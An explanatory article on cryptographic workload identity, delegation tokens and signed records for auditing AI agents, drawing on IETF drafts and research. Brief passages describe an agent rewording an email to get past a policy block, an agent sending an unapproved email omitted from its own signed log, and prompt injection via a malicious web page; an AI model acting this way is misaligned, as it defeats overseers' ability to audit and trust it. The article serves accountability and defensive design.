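# Workload identity and signed execution records for tracing AI agent actions

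## What a verifiable record of agent actions has to show

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by calling other software, sending messages, spending money, or passing part of a job to another agent. When a job passes through agents at several companies, it can be hard to find out afterwards which agent did what. Workload identity gives each piece of running software (a workload) a name that it can prove cryptographically. Signed execution records are short accounts of single tasks, which the software signs so that someone who did not observe the task can check them later.

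Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user wants a refund but cannot tell whether the fault lies with their own agent, the agency's or the airline's. All three companies may well keep logs, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that such logs capture isolated events. A payment system typically records "payment executed" but not what the user wanted, who approved the payment or how the instruction reached the system.

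In May 2026, Singapore organised a meeting of AI scientists, developers and government safety institutes that produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is "traceable identity": each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are narrow in scope, expire, and cannot be transferred to another agent. The participants wanted this so that a company dealing with an agent can check what it is dealing with, an investigator can later attribute an action to a particular agent or deployment, and somebody can intervene when a system malfunctions or causes harm.

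### Five questions

To settle the flight dispute, an investigator would need answers to five questions.

1. Who acted? The user needs to know which software, run by which company, sent each message and issued the ticket.
2. On whose authority? The user authorised a cheap fare. Some agent committed to an expensive one, and either it had permission from further up the chain or it had none.
3. What did each agent do? "Booked a flight" is too thin. The useful details are the fare class and price that each agent asked for and received.
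4. In what order? If the agency's agent settled on business class before the airline's agent had offered any fares, suspicion falls on the agency. If it chose from a list with one fare left on it, much less so.
5. Is the record true and complete? Any of the three companies might end up paying the refund, and each of them keeps its own record.

Current practice often fails at the first of these. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (passwords for software). An entry made under a shared key cannot show which of the agents using it was responsible. Authority is even harder to show, as Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain with more than one step, and the flight booking has at least two.

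Records can also lose information when one agent hands a task to another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the task or the chain of delegation that led to the call. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agent systems, warns of the same loss when a coordinating agent reduces its workers' output to "the agent decided X". The order of events matters for similar reasons. In another example from *Auditable Agents*, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, the sent email looks unremarkable, and an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy.

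Nian and colleagues ask five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These largely overlap with the list above, which leaves out compliance because judging it takes a rule as well as a record. The user asked for a "cheap" flight. Unless an agent turned that word into a price limit and recorded it, even an accurate record can't show that a fare broke the limit. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and they prove that one missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log holds. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore calls for specifying the policy, the period, the required records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence.

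There may also be no single agent at fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure, since agents together can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Perhaps the user's agent passed on "cheap" without a number, the agency's agent took it to mean a discount on the list price, and the airline's agent offered its most heavily discounted seat, which happened to be in business class. A good record would show the user this sequence, but not who should pay.

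### Hashes, signatures, tokens and graphs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" one beginning 185f8db3. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, lists two properties that a hash function needs: it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, and infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. So a user who kept only the hash of the airline's fare list could later detect a switched list, however long the list was. But a hash doesn't identify who computed it, so someone able to replace both the list and the stored hash could do so undetected.

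Public-key signatures address that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. In most schemes, the signer's software hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If the airline's agent signs "economy, 120 euros" and somebody changes the price to 1,200, the check fails.

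A valid signature proves only that a holder of the private key signed these bytes. The holder may be a thief, or an administrator with a copy of the key. NIST notes that a trusted party that generates keys for someone else could pose as their owner. The signature also doesn't link the key to a name. Anyone can make a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. To rule this out, a verifier needs separate assurance of who owns the key, such as a certificate in which a trusted authority ties a name to a public key. The signed content may also be false. An agent can sign a statement that it requested economy class when it requested business, and if it writes yesterday's date in the message, the signature will still be valid.

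The proof may also become unreliable over time. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. This matters more for a record that someone may have to check in ten years than for a login that is over in a second.

Agents need a common format for what they sign, and many use the JSON Web Token, or JWT. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines it as a compact set of "claims", each a name with a value. A signed JWT has three parts separated by full stops: a header naming the algorithm, the claims, and the signature. The paper's example has three claims: an issuer (`"iss":"joe"`), an expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (`"exp":1300819380`, in March 2011), and one called `is_root` with the value true. The standard claims, all optional, also include the subject, the intended audience, the time of issue and a unique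 identifier for the token. A signed token is encoded for transport but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains it can read it.

The example token would be a poor record for outsiders because it is protected by a message authentication code, for which the writer and the checker share one secret key. The code can satisfy the checker, who knows that it did not write the token itself, but a third party cannot tell which of the two did. Evidence for third parties therefore needs a public-key signature. Even then, Jones and colleagues caution against basing a trust decision on a JWT unless the signing key is verifiably under the control of the issuer named in the token, because otherwise anyone could have signed a token that names "joe".

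The last concept is the directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of items joined by one-way links that never loop back. Suppose the user's agent asks two agencies for quotes and then books the better one. The booking depends on both quotes, and each quote depends on the user's request. A numbered list would have to put one quote before the other, even though their order made no difference. The graph leaves them unordered and still places both before the booking. Nian and colleagues observe that ordinary traces record what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the links. The Execution Context Token (ECT), one proposal for recording these links, is a JWT in which an agent signs a record of one task and names the tasks it depended on.

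### From a log to evidence

Evidence here means a record that an outsider can check without having to trust the company that produced it. Operational logs, which engineers use to run and repair systems, usually don't qualify because the people who operate them can change or delete entries without anyone outside noticing. That does little harm in debugging, but in a refund dispute the operator is one of the parties, and the other side has no reason to accept a file the operator could have edited.

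Nian and colleagues grade records on four levels. The lowest is a freely editable log. The second is an append-only log, from which entries cannot be removed. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry is linked to the one before by its hash, so that altering one breaks the links after it. The highest is a signed record, which a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Speed does not seem to be the obstacle, since checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests.

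The scale measures protection against later changes, and even its top level leaves half of the fifth question open. Zhao shows why with a hypothetical case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. The signatures cannot establish which happened, because they authenticate only the entries supplied.

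Zhao gives a short proof of this using two histories that are identical except that in one the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The signed log is the same in both, so any method that reads only that log must give the same verdict on both. It can therefore never correctly certify that every email had approval. The solution is a second record, kept by a writer the agent does not control, that would show the extra email.

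Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent recording itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". NIST uses the term differently, to mean the signer's inability to deny having signed, which a signature does supply. A company whose agent signs an account of its own behaviour can hardly deny later that the account came from its agent, but nobody else has to believe the account.

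A self-asserted record, supported only by the signature of the party it describes, is still useful, mostly as evidence against that party. If the booking agency's signed record shows that its agent requested business class, the record nearly proves the user's case. But if it shows that the agent requested the cheapest economy seat, the user has only the agency's word until the airline's record of the incoming request matches it.

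### The standing of an Internet-Draft

Many current proposals for agent records are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can write and submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to its *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status and may have no standing in the organisation unless, for example, a working group adopts them or the IETF approves them for publication in its numbered RFC series. A draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors must issue a new version to keep it active.

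An individual draft belongs to its authors, who can change it as they like. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) explains that when a working group adopts a draft, the authors hand control of changes to the group, which can then rewrite any part of the text. The file name usually shows whether a draft has been adopted, since an individual draft's name includes an author's surname, while an adopted draft's includes "ietf" and the name of the group. Adoption is not approval, because the group need not agree with everything in the document and may never publish it.

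*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) began as an individual draft on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) adopted it, and by September 2026 it had become draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose is still an individual draft, in a version that expires on 11 March 2027. The ECT proposal of February 2026 was also an individual draft, and it expired on 29 August without being adopted. JWT is much better established, having been an RFC on the IETF's standards track since 2015. The drafts use the same capitalised "MUST" as finished standards, but Zhao notes that in a draft the word binds only those who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty.

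## How an agent proves which workload it is

When the booking agency's agent asks the airline for fares, the airline receives only a message over a network connection. The message can contain the agency's name, but any sender could have put it there. Workload identity systems solve this in two stages. Soon after the agent starts, an issuer at the agency gives it a credential that ties the agent's name to a public key. The agent then proves, for each connection or request, that it holds the matching private key.

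### From a new process to a signed credential

A program that has just started needs a secret to prove its identity, but a secret stored in its configuration can leak. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids the need for a stored secret by having the platform identify the program from outside. It is an open standard for workload names and the credentials that carry them, which Kasselman and colleagues describe as widely deployed and mature. In the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking`, `agency.example` is the trust domain and `/agent/booking` names a workload inside it.

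SPIRE is an open-source implementation of SPIFFE. It has a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own word for the helper is "agent", which has nothing to do with AI.) For the agency's booking agent, it works roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule with the server. The rule might give the name above to any process that runs under the user account `fare-agent` from a program file with a particular hash.
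2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The booking agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, then looks up that process's account and program file.
4. If these match the rule, the agent gets a private key and a certificate in which the server ties the matching public key to the SPIFFE ID. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it runs out.

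In some systems, the workload generates its own key pair and sends out only the public key. In SPIRE's usual certificate flow, the helper generates the pair and gives it to the workload, so an administrator who controls the machine could obtain the private key and sign as the agent. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) leaves the exchange between workload and issuer to each deployment.

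A workload's name is only as precise as the rule that assigns it. A rule that checks only the user account gives the same name to every program running under that account. This is a common problem with coding agents on laptops. An agent that an engineer starts from a terminal normally runs under the engineer's account, and if it also uses the engineer's cloud login, the cloud provider's log attributes all its actions to the engineer. To be distinguished from the engineer, the agent needs its own account or container and a credential that the engineer doesn't use.

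The agency also runs the issuer, so it could give the booking agent's name to any software. The airline learns from a valid credential that the agency's issuer vouched for this key under this name. That may be enough in a refund dispute, since the agency is presumably responsible for its agents whichever program was running. The credential is much weaker evidence of which program that was. Establishing that requires attestation of the software itself.

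### The identity token and the proof token

Certificates suit encrypted connections. For individual requests, the WIMSE working group has defined two JSON Web Tokens that are sent with the message. The issuer provides the Workload Identity Token (WIT), which lasts for hours. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), a working-group draft intended for the standards track, defines the WIT's contents. The agent creates the Workload Proof Token (WPT) and signs it with the private key that matches the WIT. SPIFFE has its own profile of the WIT, so a SPIFFE ID can go in either a certificate or a token.

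Suppose the booking agent asks the airline for a quote at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The two tokens might contain the following.

| Token | Claim | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | `sub` | The workload's name (required) | `spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking` |
| WIT | `exp` | Expiry time (required) | 1796122800, which is 11:00 |
| WIT | `cnf` | The workload's public key and its signature algorithm (required) | An Ed25519 key |
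| WIT | `iss` | The issuer (recommended) | `https://id.agency.example` |
| WIT | `jti` | A unique identifier for this token (optional) | `wit-5502` |
| WPT | `aud` | The service the proof is meant for | `https://api.airline.example/quotes` |
| WPT | `exp` | Expiry time | 1796119260, which is 10:01 |
| WPT | `jti` | A unique identifier for this proof | `wpt-90317` |
| WPT | `wth` | A hash of the WIT | The hash of the token above |

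The issuer signs the Workload Identity Token (WIT) with its key, and the agent signs the Workload Proof Token (WPT) with its own. Campbell and colleagues rule out shared-key algorithms for the agent's proof, so the proof can also serve as evidence for third parties.

The airline needs the public key of the agency's issuer to verify the WIT. It must not fetch that key from an address in the token, because a forger could then write a WIT naming the agency's agent, sign it, and link to the forger's own key. Campbell and colleagues therefore require each service to receive, through a separate secure route, a list of the trust domains it accepts and the issuers and keys that belong to each. When two companies are involved, someone has to set this up in advance.

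### A request for a fare

The booking agent's request to the airline would look something like this, with the tokens shortened:

```
POST /quotes HTTP/1.1
Host: api.airline.example
Content-Type: application/json
Workload-Identity-Token: eyJ0eXAiOiJ3aXQrand0Ii...
Workload-Proof-Token: eyJ0eXAiOiJ3cHQrand0Ii...

{"from": "BER", "to": "LIS", "cabin": "economy"}
```

The airline reads the trust domain from the WIT's `sub` claim, picks the issuer key it holds for `agency.example`, and checks the WIT's signature and expiry. It then uses the agent's public key from `cnf` to check the WPT's signature. It also checks that the WIT's hash matches `wth`, that `aud` is its own address, that the WPT hasn't expired, and that it hasn't seen this `jti` before. After all these checks pass, it decides whether the agent may ask for quotes.

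The comparison with `wth` is needed because two WITs can contain the same key, and the WPT's signature would then match both. A careless issuer might, for example, give an attacker a WIT that pairs the attacker's name with the booking agent's public key. Without `wth`, the attacker could attach the booking agent's WPT to that WIT, and the airline would record the request under the attacker's name.

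Now suppose a thief finds a copy of this request in one of the agency's debugging logs at 10:20. If the agency had used an API key, the copy would contain the key, and the thief could send a new request for a business-class ticket. The airline would accept it, because an API key is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who presents it. The airline's records would then attribute the request to the agency's agent. The stolen WIT is also still valid for another 40 minutes, but the proof that came with it expired at 10:01, and the thief can't sign a new one without the private key. Campbell and colleagues forbid using a WIT as a bearer token, and put it in its own header instead of the usual `Authorization` header.

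An attacker who steals the private key or takes over the running agent can still produce as many valid proofs as they like. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in protected hardware where possible but don't require it. An attacker inside a gateway that relays the request could also change "economy" to "business" before 10:01 and forward both tokens unchanged, because none of the WPT claims in the table covers the message body.

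Campbell and colleagues allow a service to accept older bearer tokens alongside WITs while it switches over, and Salowey and colleagues expect some deployments to keep bearer tokens for legacy systems. The same agent's name could then appear in the same log based on quite different evidence, so the log should record which kind of credential the caller used.

### Proof tokens, signed messages and mutual TLS

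A WPT is one of three common ways for an agent to prove that it holds its key. The most established is mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates while setting up an encrypted connection. This works well when the agent connects directly to the service. But many requests pass through a proxy or gateway that ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the service receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's.

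Mutual TLS also leaves little for a third party to check. The agent signs only while the connection is being set up. After that, both ends protect their messages with shared secret keys, so even a full recording of the session would not prove to an outsider who asked for what, and the airline has only its own log entry as a record of the request.

A WPT's signature passes through gateways intact, and an outsider can check it later. In the example, it would show that somebody with the booking agent's key prepared a call to the airline's quote service and that the proof expired at 10:01, but not which cabin the agent asked for.

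HTTP Message Signatures are the best of the three for settling the flight dispute, because the agent signs parts of the request itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe a WIMSE profile in which the signature must cover the method (such as POST), the path and query, a hash of the body, and the WIT. Changing "economy" to "business" after signing would invalidate the signature. If the airline kept the whole request with its signature, it could show an arbitrator what the agency's key had signed. The profile also lets the service sign its response, which would give the agency equally good evidence of the fares the airline offered. Signing the response is optional, so a user who suspects the airline may not have this evidence.

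If the agent signs the message, a gateway that rewrites the path will invalidate the signature. Kasselman and colleagues also point out that the agent has to sign the host name separately, because the path and query don't include it. Otherwise an attacker may be able to send the signed request to a different service. Neither a WPT nor a signed message is tied to the connection that carries it, so services have to use short lifetimes, named audiences and checks for repeated identifiers to guard against replays.

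These checks were designed for a service deciding within milliseconds whether to let a caller in, but an investigator may need to repeat them a year later. By then the WIT will have expired, which matters little if there is good evidence of when the airline received it. The issuer may also have replaced its signing key, in which case the investigator can repeat the checks only if someone kept the old public key and proof that it belonged to the agency at the time.

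### AIMS and what it asks of audit logs

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, applies this machinery to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until it meets a stopping condition. The draft's conceptual model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a stack that starts with identifiers and builds up through credentials, provisioning, authentication and authorisation, with monitoring above them and policy and compliance alongside. It introduces no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, calls the problem "an assembly gap", meaning that the standards existed but people kept inventing replacements for them.

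The work began in January 2026 with Kasselman and Lombardo's *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which dealt only with agents calling other agents. By March it covered agents' interactions in general and had two more authors, and engineers from OpenAI and Okta joined over the following months. The last individual version, 03, is dated 6 July. The WIMSE group has adopted the work, but competing proposals remain. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses AIMS alongside two independently developed proposals for agent authorisation, both called AAuth.

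AIMS requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and a credential that expires. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because the keys convey no identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace.

The drafts are less strict about what an issuer must check before it hands out a credential. The March 2026 version had a separate layer for attestation, which it compared to checking a person's identity before opening an account. By June, this had become "posture assessment", one part of provisioning. The draft doesn't require a particular kind of evidence, which can be anything from hardware measurements to an assertion by the operator. Two agents can therefore hold equally valid credentials after very different checks. A credential may include the evidence behind it, but if it doesn't, an investigator will have to ask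 the issuer.

Under the June text, the identifier should stay stable for as long as the workload identity exists, because audit records rely on it. When an agent acts for a user or another system, the audit trail has to record that too. The draft also recommends that services log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. This is sensible for bearer tokens, since anyone who can read the log could otherwise reuse them. But an investigator can't check a signature from a hash. If the airline keeps only the hash of a WIT, an outsider has only the airline's word that it saw a valid token, unless somebody else kept the token. An expired WIT is much safer to keep in full than a bearer token, because a WIT alone was never enough to gain access.

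### Agents on somebody else's platform

So far the agency has run its own issuer, but many companies rent agents from a platform. The platform may start thousands of agents for its customers, too many for an administrator at every outside service to register individually. The *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft by engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto and Ping Identity, is meant for this case. It builds on OAuth, a widely used framework in which an authorisation server issues access tokens for a service. The first version, which Carleton (2026) published in August, was a profile of AIMS.

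The outside service's authorisation server is configured once to trust the platform's identity provider. When an agent needs access, the provider signs a short-lived grant naming that one agent, and the agent exchanges the grant for an access token. The server must not reject an agent merely because it has no earlier record of that agent. It applies its own policy to decide what the agent may do, and can take into account the platform's statements about the agent.

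The name in the grant is an opaque identifier that the platform never gives to another agent. If a platform reused names, last year's purchases could appear to belong to an agent that started this morning. Because the identifier is opaque, someone reading the service's log can tell only that the same agent made several requests. They would have to ask the platform whose agent it was and how its owner had set it up. The draft covers agents acting on their own behalf and excludes access on behalf of a user, so it wouldn't by itself connect a ticket to the person who wanted it.

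It is an individual draft, and a note in the November version calls it early and exploratory and says it does not describe a shipped design. On 8 December, Anthropic called it an open standard in an announcement also titled *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) and introduced support for it in two products. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that support is in public beta for Claude Tag, which works in Slack channels, and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept the grants on servers that let agents use their tools. CVS Health uses them to connect its agents to internal tools.

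Anthropic argues for the change partly because it helps with tracing and partly because it gives more control over individual agents. Cutting off one agent that uses a shared key means replacing the key for every agent that shares it. Pogorelec reports a more everyday benefit at CVS Health, where teams can build agents without waiting for an administrator to configure access for each one. That convenience may do more for adoption than the ability to trace actions in a future investigation.

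Some deployments that replace API keys don't identify individual agents. *Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026) describes a feature of Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks. Its tasks can obtain a signed token that expires after five minutes and exchange it for temporary access to Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. The token's subject identifies the customer's organisation, project and environment (such as production or testing). This improves security because a leaked token soon stops working. But two tasks in the same project and environment have the same subject, so an investigator can't tell from the subject which of them made a call.

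### What the name refers to

Trigger.dev uses the identifier to name an environment, while the Workload Authorization Grant uses it to name a single agent. The WIMSE architecture (Salowey et al.) permits both. It lets an identifier stand for a logical workload or for one running instance, and requires the receiving service to interpret it as the trust domain intended. An outsider cannot tell from the name `spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking` alone whether it refers to a logical workload or a running instance.

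Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026 discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. People have often been vague about whether these identify a piece of software or one running copy of it. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how an enterprise might identify agents and what metadata is essential in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST drew on public comments on that paper for the first post in a series on agent identity, where it warned against returning to outdated security practices. The second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

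If the agency runs forty copies of its booking agent under one name and one copy has an out-of-date fare table, the airline can't tell from its log which copy is faulty. The public key in the WIT might help, since SPIRE helpers on different machines generate different keys, but copies on the same machine that match the same rule can receive the same key. The optional `jti` claim identifies an issued token and could be matched against the issuer's records, if the issuer kept them.

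Kasselman and colleagues describe the agent as a program that calls a language model, which is usually a service running elsewhere. The agent's identity credential therefore names the program, not the model. The agency running the agent could switch to a different model, or the supplier could update the existing one, and the agent would keep the same name and its credential would remain valid. If the agent then began to interpret "cheap" differently, the credential would not show that the model had changed.

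A workload name also doesn't identify a conversation. One process can serve hundreds of users under the same key, so only a request or session identifier in the log can separate one user's booking from another's. Sub-agents are even harder to identify. If the booking agent creates a helper agent inside its own process to compare fares, the helper will probably use the parent's key, and the airline can't distinguish them. If the helper runs in its own container, the issuer can give it a separate name, but only if it can do so fast enough, since the helper may exist for just two seconds.

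Workload names shouldn't be as specific as possible, because services write their access rules around them. An airline can allow "the agency's booking agent" to request quotes, but it can't write a rule in advance for run 4,821 of version 7. Campbell and colleagues permit only one workload identifier in each credential, which must be the one the access decision depends on. A version or run number can go in an additional claim, but a service that doesn't understand the claim must ignore it. Outside closed environments, anyone adding a new claim must also register it with IANA, the body that keeps the internet's lists of protocol names. The agency could therefore add the model version to its WITs now for its own use, but it couldn't rely on the airline to process it.

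Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs all this detail. Knowing which software is calling does little to help a service decide whether to allow the call, and a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who the user is. In the flight dispute, a coarse name could be enough for the airline to establish that the agency is accountable for the request. The agency would then need its own, more detailed records to find out which copy, model or sub-agent went wrong.

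## How delegated authority is recorded between agents

A service can use a verified workload name to identify the software calling it, but not who the software works for or what that person allowed it to do. Companies usually put this information in a second token, which an authorisation server signs. The agent sends this token with proof of its own identity, such as a WIT and WPT. To keep the first example inside one company, suppose the user deals directly with the booking agency. The agency's booking agent works for the user and hands the fare search to a sub-agent.

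### Token Exchange and the `act` claim

OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets software exchange one token for another. The requester sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user whose authority it wants to use. The requester can also send an actor token, which identifies the software that will use that authority. In the new token, `sub` identifies the user and `act` identifies the software. If the server leaves out `act`, the request appears to come directly from the user, which OAuth calls impersonation.

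The user logs in and receives a token with three permissions (the examples omit the issuer, audience and times):

```
{ "sub": "user-318",
  "scope": "fares.search bookings.create bookings.cancel" }
```

The booking agent exchanges this token for one with the two permissions it needs:

```
{ "sub": "user-318",
  "scope": "fares.search bookings.create",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking" } }
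```

The fare agent then exchanges the booking agent's token for its own:

```
{ "sub": "user-318",
  "scope": "fares.search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://agency.example/agent/fares",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://agency.example/agent/booking" } } }
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The token's scope should shrink at each hop, so that if a malicious web page tricks the fare agent into trying to buy a ticket, its token won't allow the purchase.

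Token Exchange doesn't guarantee this narrowing. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes that often only the issuer's own policy stops a later hop from exceeding an earlier one. The last token above contains `fares.search` but no earlier scopes, so a reader can't check that the booking agent ever held that permission. The scopes are also too coarse for the flight dispute, because `bookings.create` covers a business-class ticket as well as a cheap one.

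The inner names are weaker evidence than the outer one. The authorisation server signs the whole token, but the booking agent signs nothing to confirm that it handed over the search. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as "informational only" and doesn't define how to preserve the chain across successive exchanges. The paper proposes six profiles to fill this gap.

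### Transaction Tokens

Once the agency has accepted the user's request, the request may pass through a dozen internal services. Transaction Tokens carry the user's identity and the details of the request between them. Under the design by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, each trust domain has exactly one logical Transaction Token Service. The agency's gateway sends this service the user's access token and the details of the request. The service checks them and returns a signed JWT that typically lasts for minutes or less:

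```
{ "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "aud": "agency.example",
  "txn": "trip-7f31",
  "sub": "user-318",
  "scope": "fares.search bookings.create",
  "req_wl": "gateway.agency.example",
  "tctx": { "from": "BER", "to": "LIS",
            "cabin": "economy", "max_price_eur": 150 } }
```

The `txn` claim identifies the transaction, so the agency can find every log entry for it. The `tctx` claim holds details that should stay the same throughout the transaction, which solves the problem of coarse scopes here. If the agency turns "cheap" into a limit of 150 euros at the start, every later service receives the same limit, and the signature exposes any change to it.

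A service that receives the token must include it unmodified in its own calls. A workload can ask for a replacement, for instance to narrow the scope or add details. The issuer must refuse if the old token has expired. Otherwise, it must keep `txn`, `sub` and `aud` the same and must not widen the scope. Tulshibagwale and colleagues are wary of replacements because they can defeat the purpose of a token meant to stay fixed.

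The `req_wl` claim names the workload that requested the token, and its format has changed. In the version of July 2025, the IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2025), it grew into a list. If the fare agent asked for a replacement, the issuer added its name after the gateway's:

```
"req_wl": [ "gateway.agency.example", "fares.agency.example" ]
```

By January 2026 the IETF draft defined `req_wl` as a single value. The July 2026 version still defines it as one string, but also requires the issuer to preserve the chain of workloads that requested the earlier tokens. It doesn't specify how, so two compliant issuers could record the chain differently.

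Transaction Tokens also make poor long-term evidence. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services to log a complete token, and allow only a hash or the contents without the signature. An investigator therefore can't check the signature later, as with a hashed WIT, and has to rely on the agency's other records, such as the issuer's log.

The design is nevertheless further along than most proposals for agents. By September 2026, the OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December.

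### The extension for agents

The base transaction token has no standard field that distinguishes a person's direct request from one that came through several agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft last updated in October 2026, adds one called `agentic_ctx`.

Suppose the booking agent starts the transaction, the fare agent continues it, and a third agent converts currencies. If the fare and currency agents each request a replacement token, the fields change as follows.

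| Field | First token | Fare agent's replacement | Currency agent's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The user | The user | The user |
| `act.sub` | Booking agent | Booking agent | Booking agent |
| `originator.id` | Booking agent | Booking agent | Booking agent |
| `proximate_agent.id` | Booking agent | Fare agent | Currency agent |
| `hop_count` | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last three fields are inside `agentic_ctx`. The May 2026 version by Raut used `current_actor` instead of `proximate_agent`, so logs from early implementations may contain the older name.

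In the currency agent's token, `agentic_ctx` no longer names the fare agent. The name may still appear in `req_wl`, because Raut tells issuers to add each requester there, separated by commas "per the base specification". The current base draft has no such rule, but its change notes mention an earlier clarification about several workloads in `req_wl`, so Raut may be following text that the working group later dropped.

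Raut mainly proposes keeping a log at the Transaction Token Service, the only party that observes every exchange. For each exchange, the service should record the transaction, the time, the agent and the resulting hop count, preferably in tamper-evident storage. Someone with access to the log could reconstruct the whole sequence of token requests.

The extension can also carry the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain, so a poorly vetted outside agent can't gain a better rating by sending its request through a trusted internal one. Raut requires the infrastructure around the agent to handle token exchange, out of the language model's reach, because a malicious prompt could otherwise induce the model to request or leak credentials. An optional session identifier helps engineers find the right conversation in an agent's own logs, but the agent's infrastructure supplies it and nobody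 verifies it.

### The OAuth Actor Profile

Many services infer who is acting from the OAuth client identifier, which identifies a software registration. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that this fails when one registration covers several agents or a request crosses company boundaries. The profile sets common rules for the `act` (actor) claim in access tokens, Transaction Tokens and the signed assertions that software exchanges for access tokens. It is an individual draft from April 2026 and expires on 1 November.

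Every actor gets an `iss` claim as well as a `sub`, because two companies might both have an agent called `booking`. This `iss` gives the naming system for the actor and doesn't have to match the token's issuer. A recommended `sub_profile` claim classifies the actor, for example as `ai_agent` or `service`. For the fare agent, the result would be:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "fares",
  "iss": "https://id.agency.example",
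  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking",
    "iss": "https://id.agency.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent" } }
```

McGuinness also forbids issuers to drop or rewrite earlier actors. Each server sets a maximum depth, and if a new actor would exceed it, the server must reject the request instead of shortening the chain. Servers that handle chains across companies should allow at least four actors.

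These rules conflict with Raut's. When the fare agent obtains a new token as the new actor, McGuinness puts the fare agent in the outermost `act` and nests the booking agent inside it. Raut forbids any change to `act`, so it still names only the booking agent. An investigator who doesn't know which draft the issuer followed could easily blame the wrong agent.

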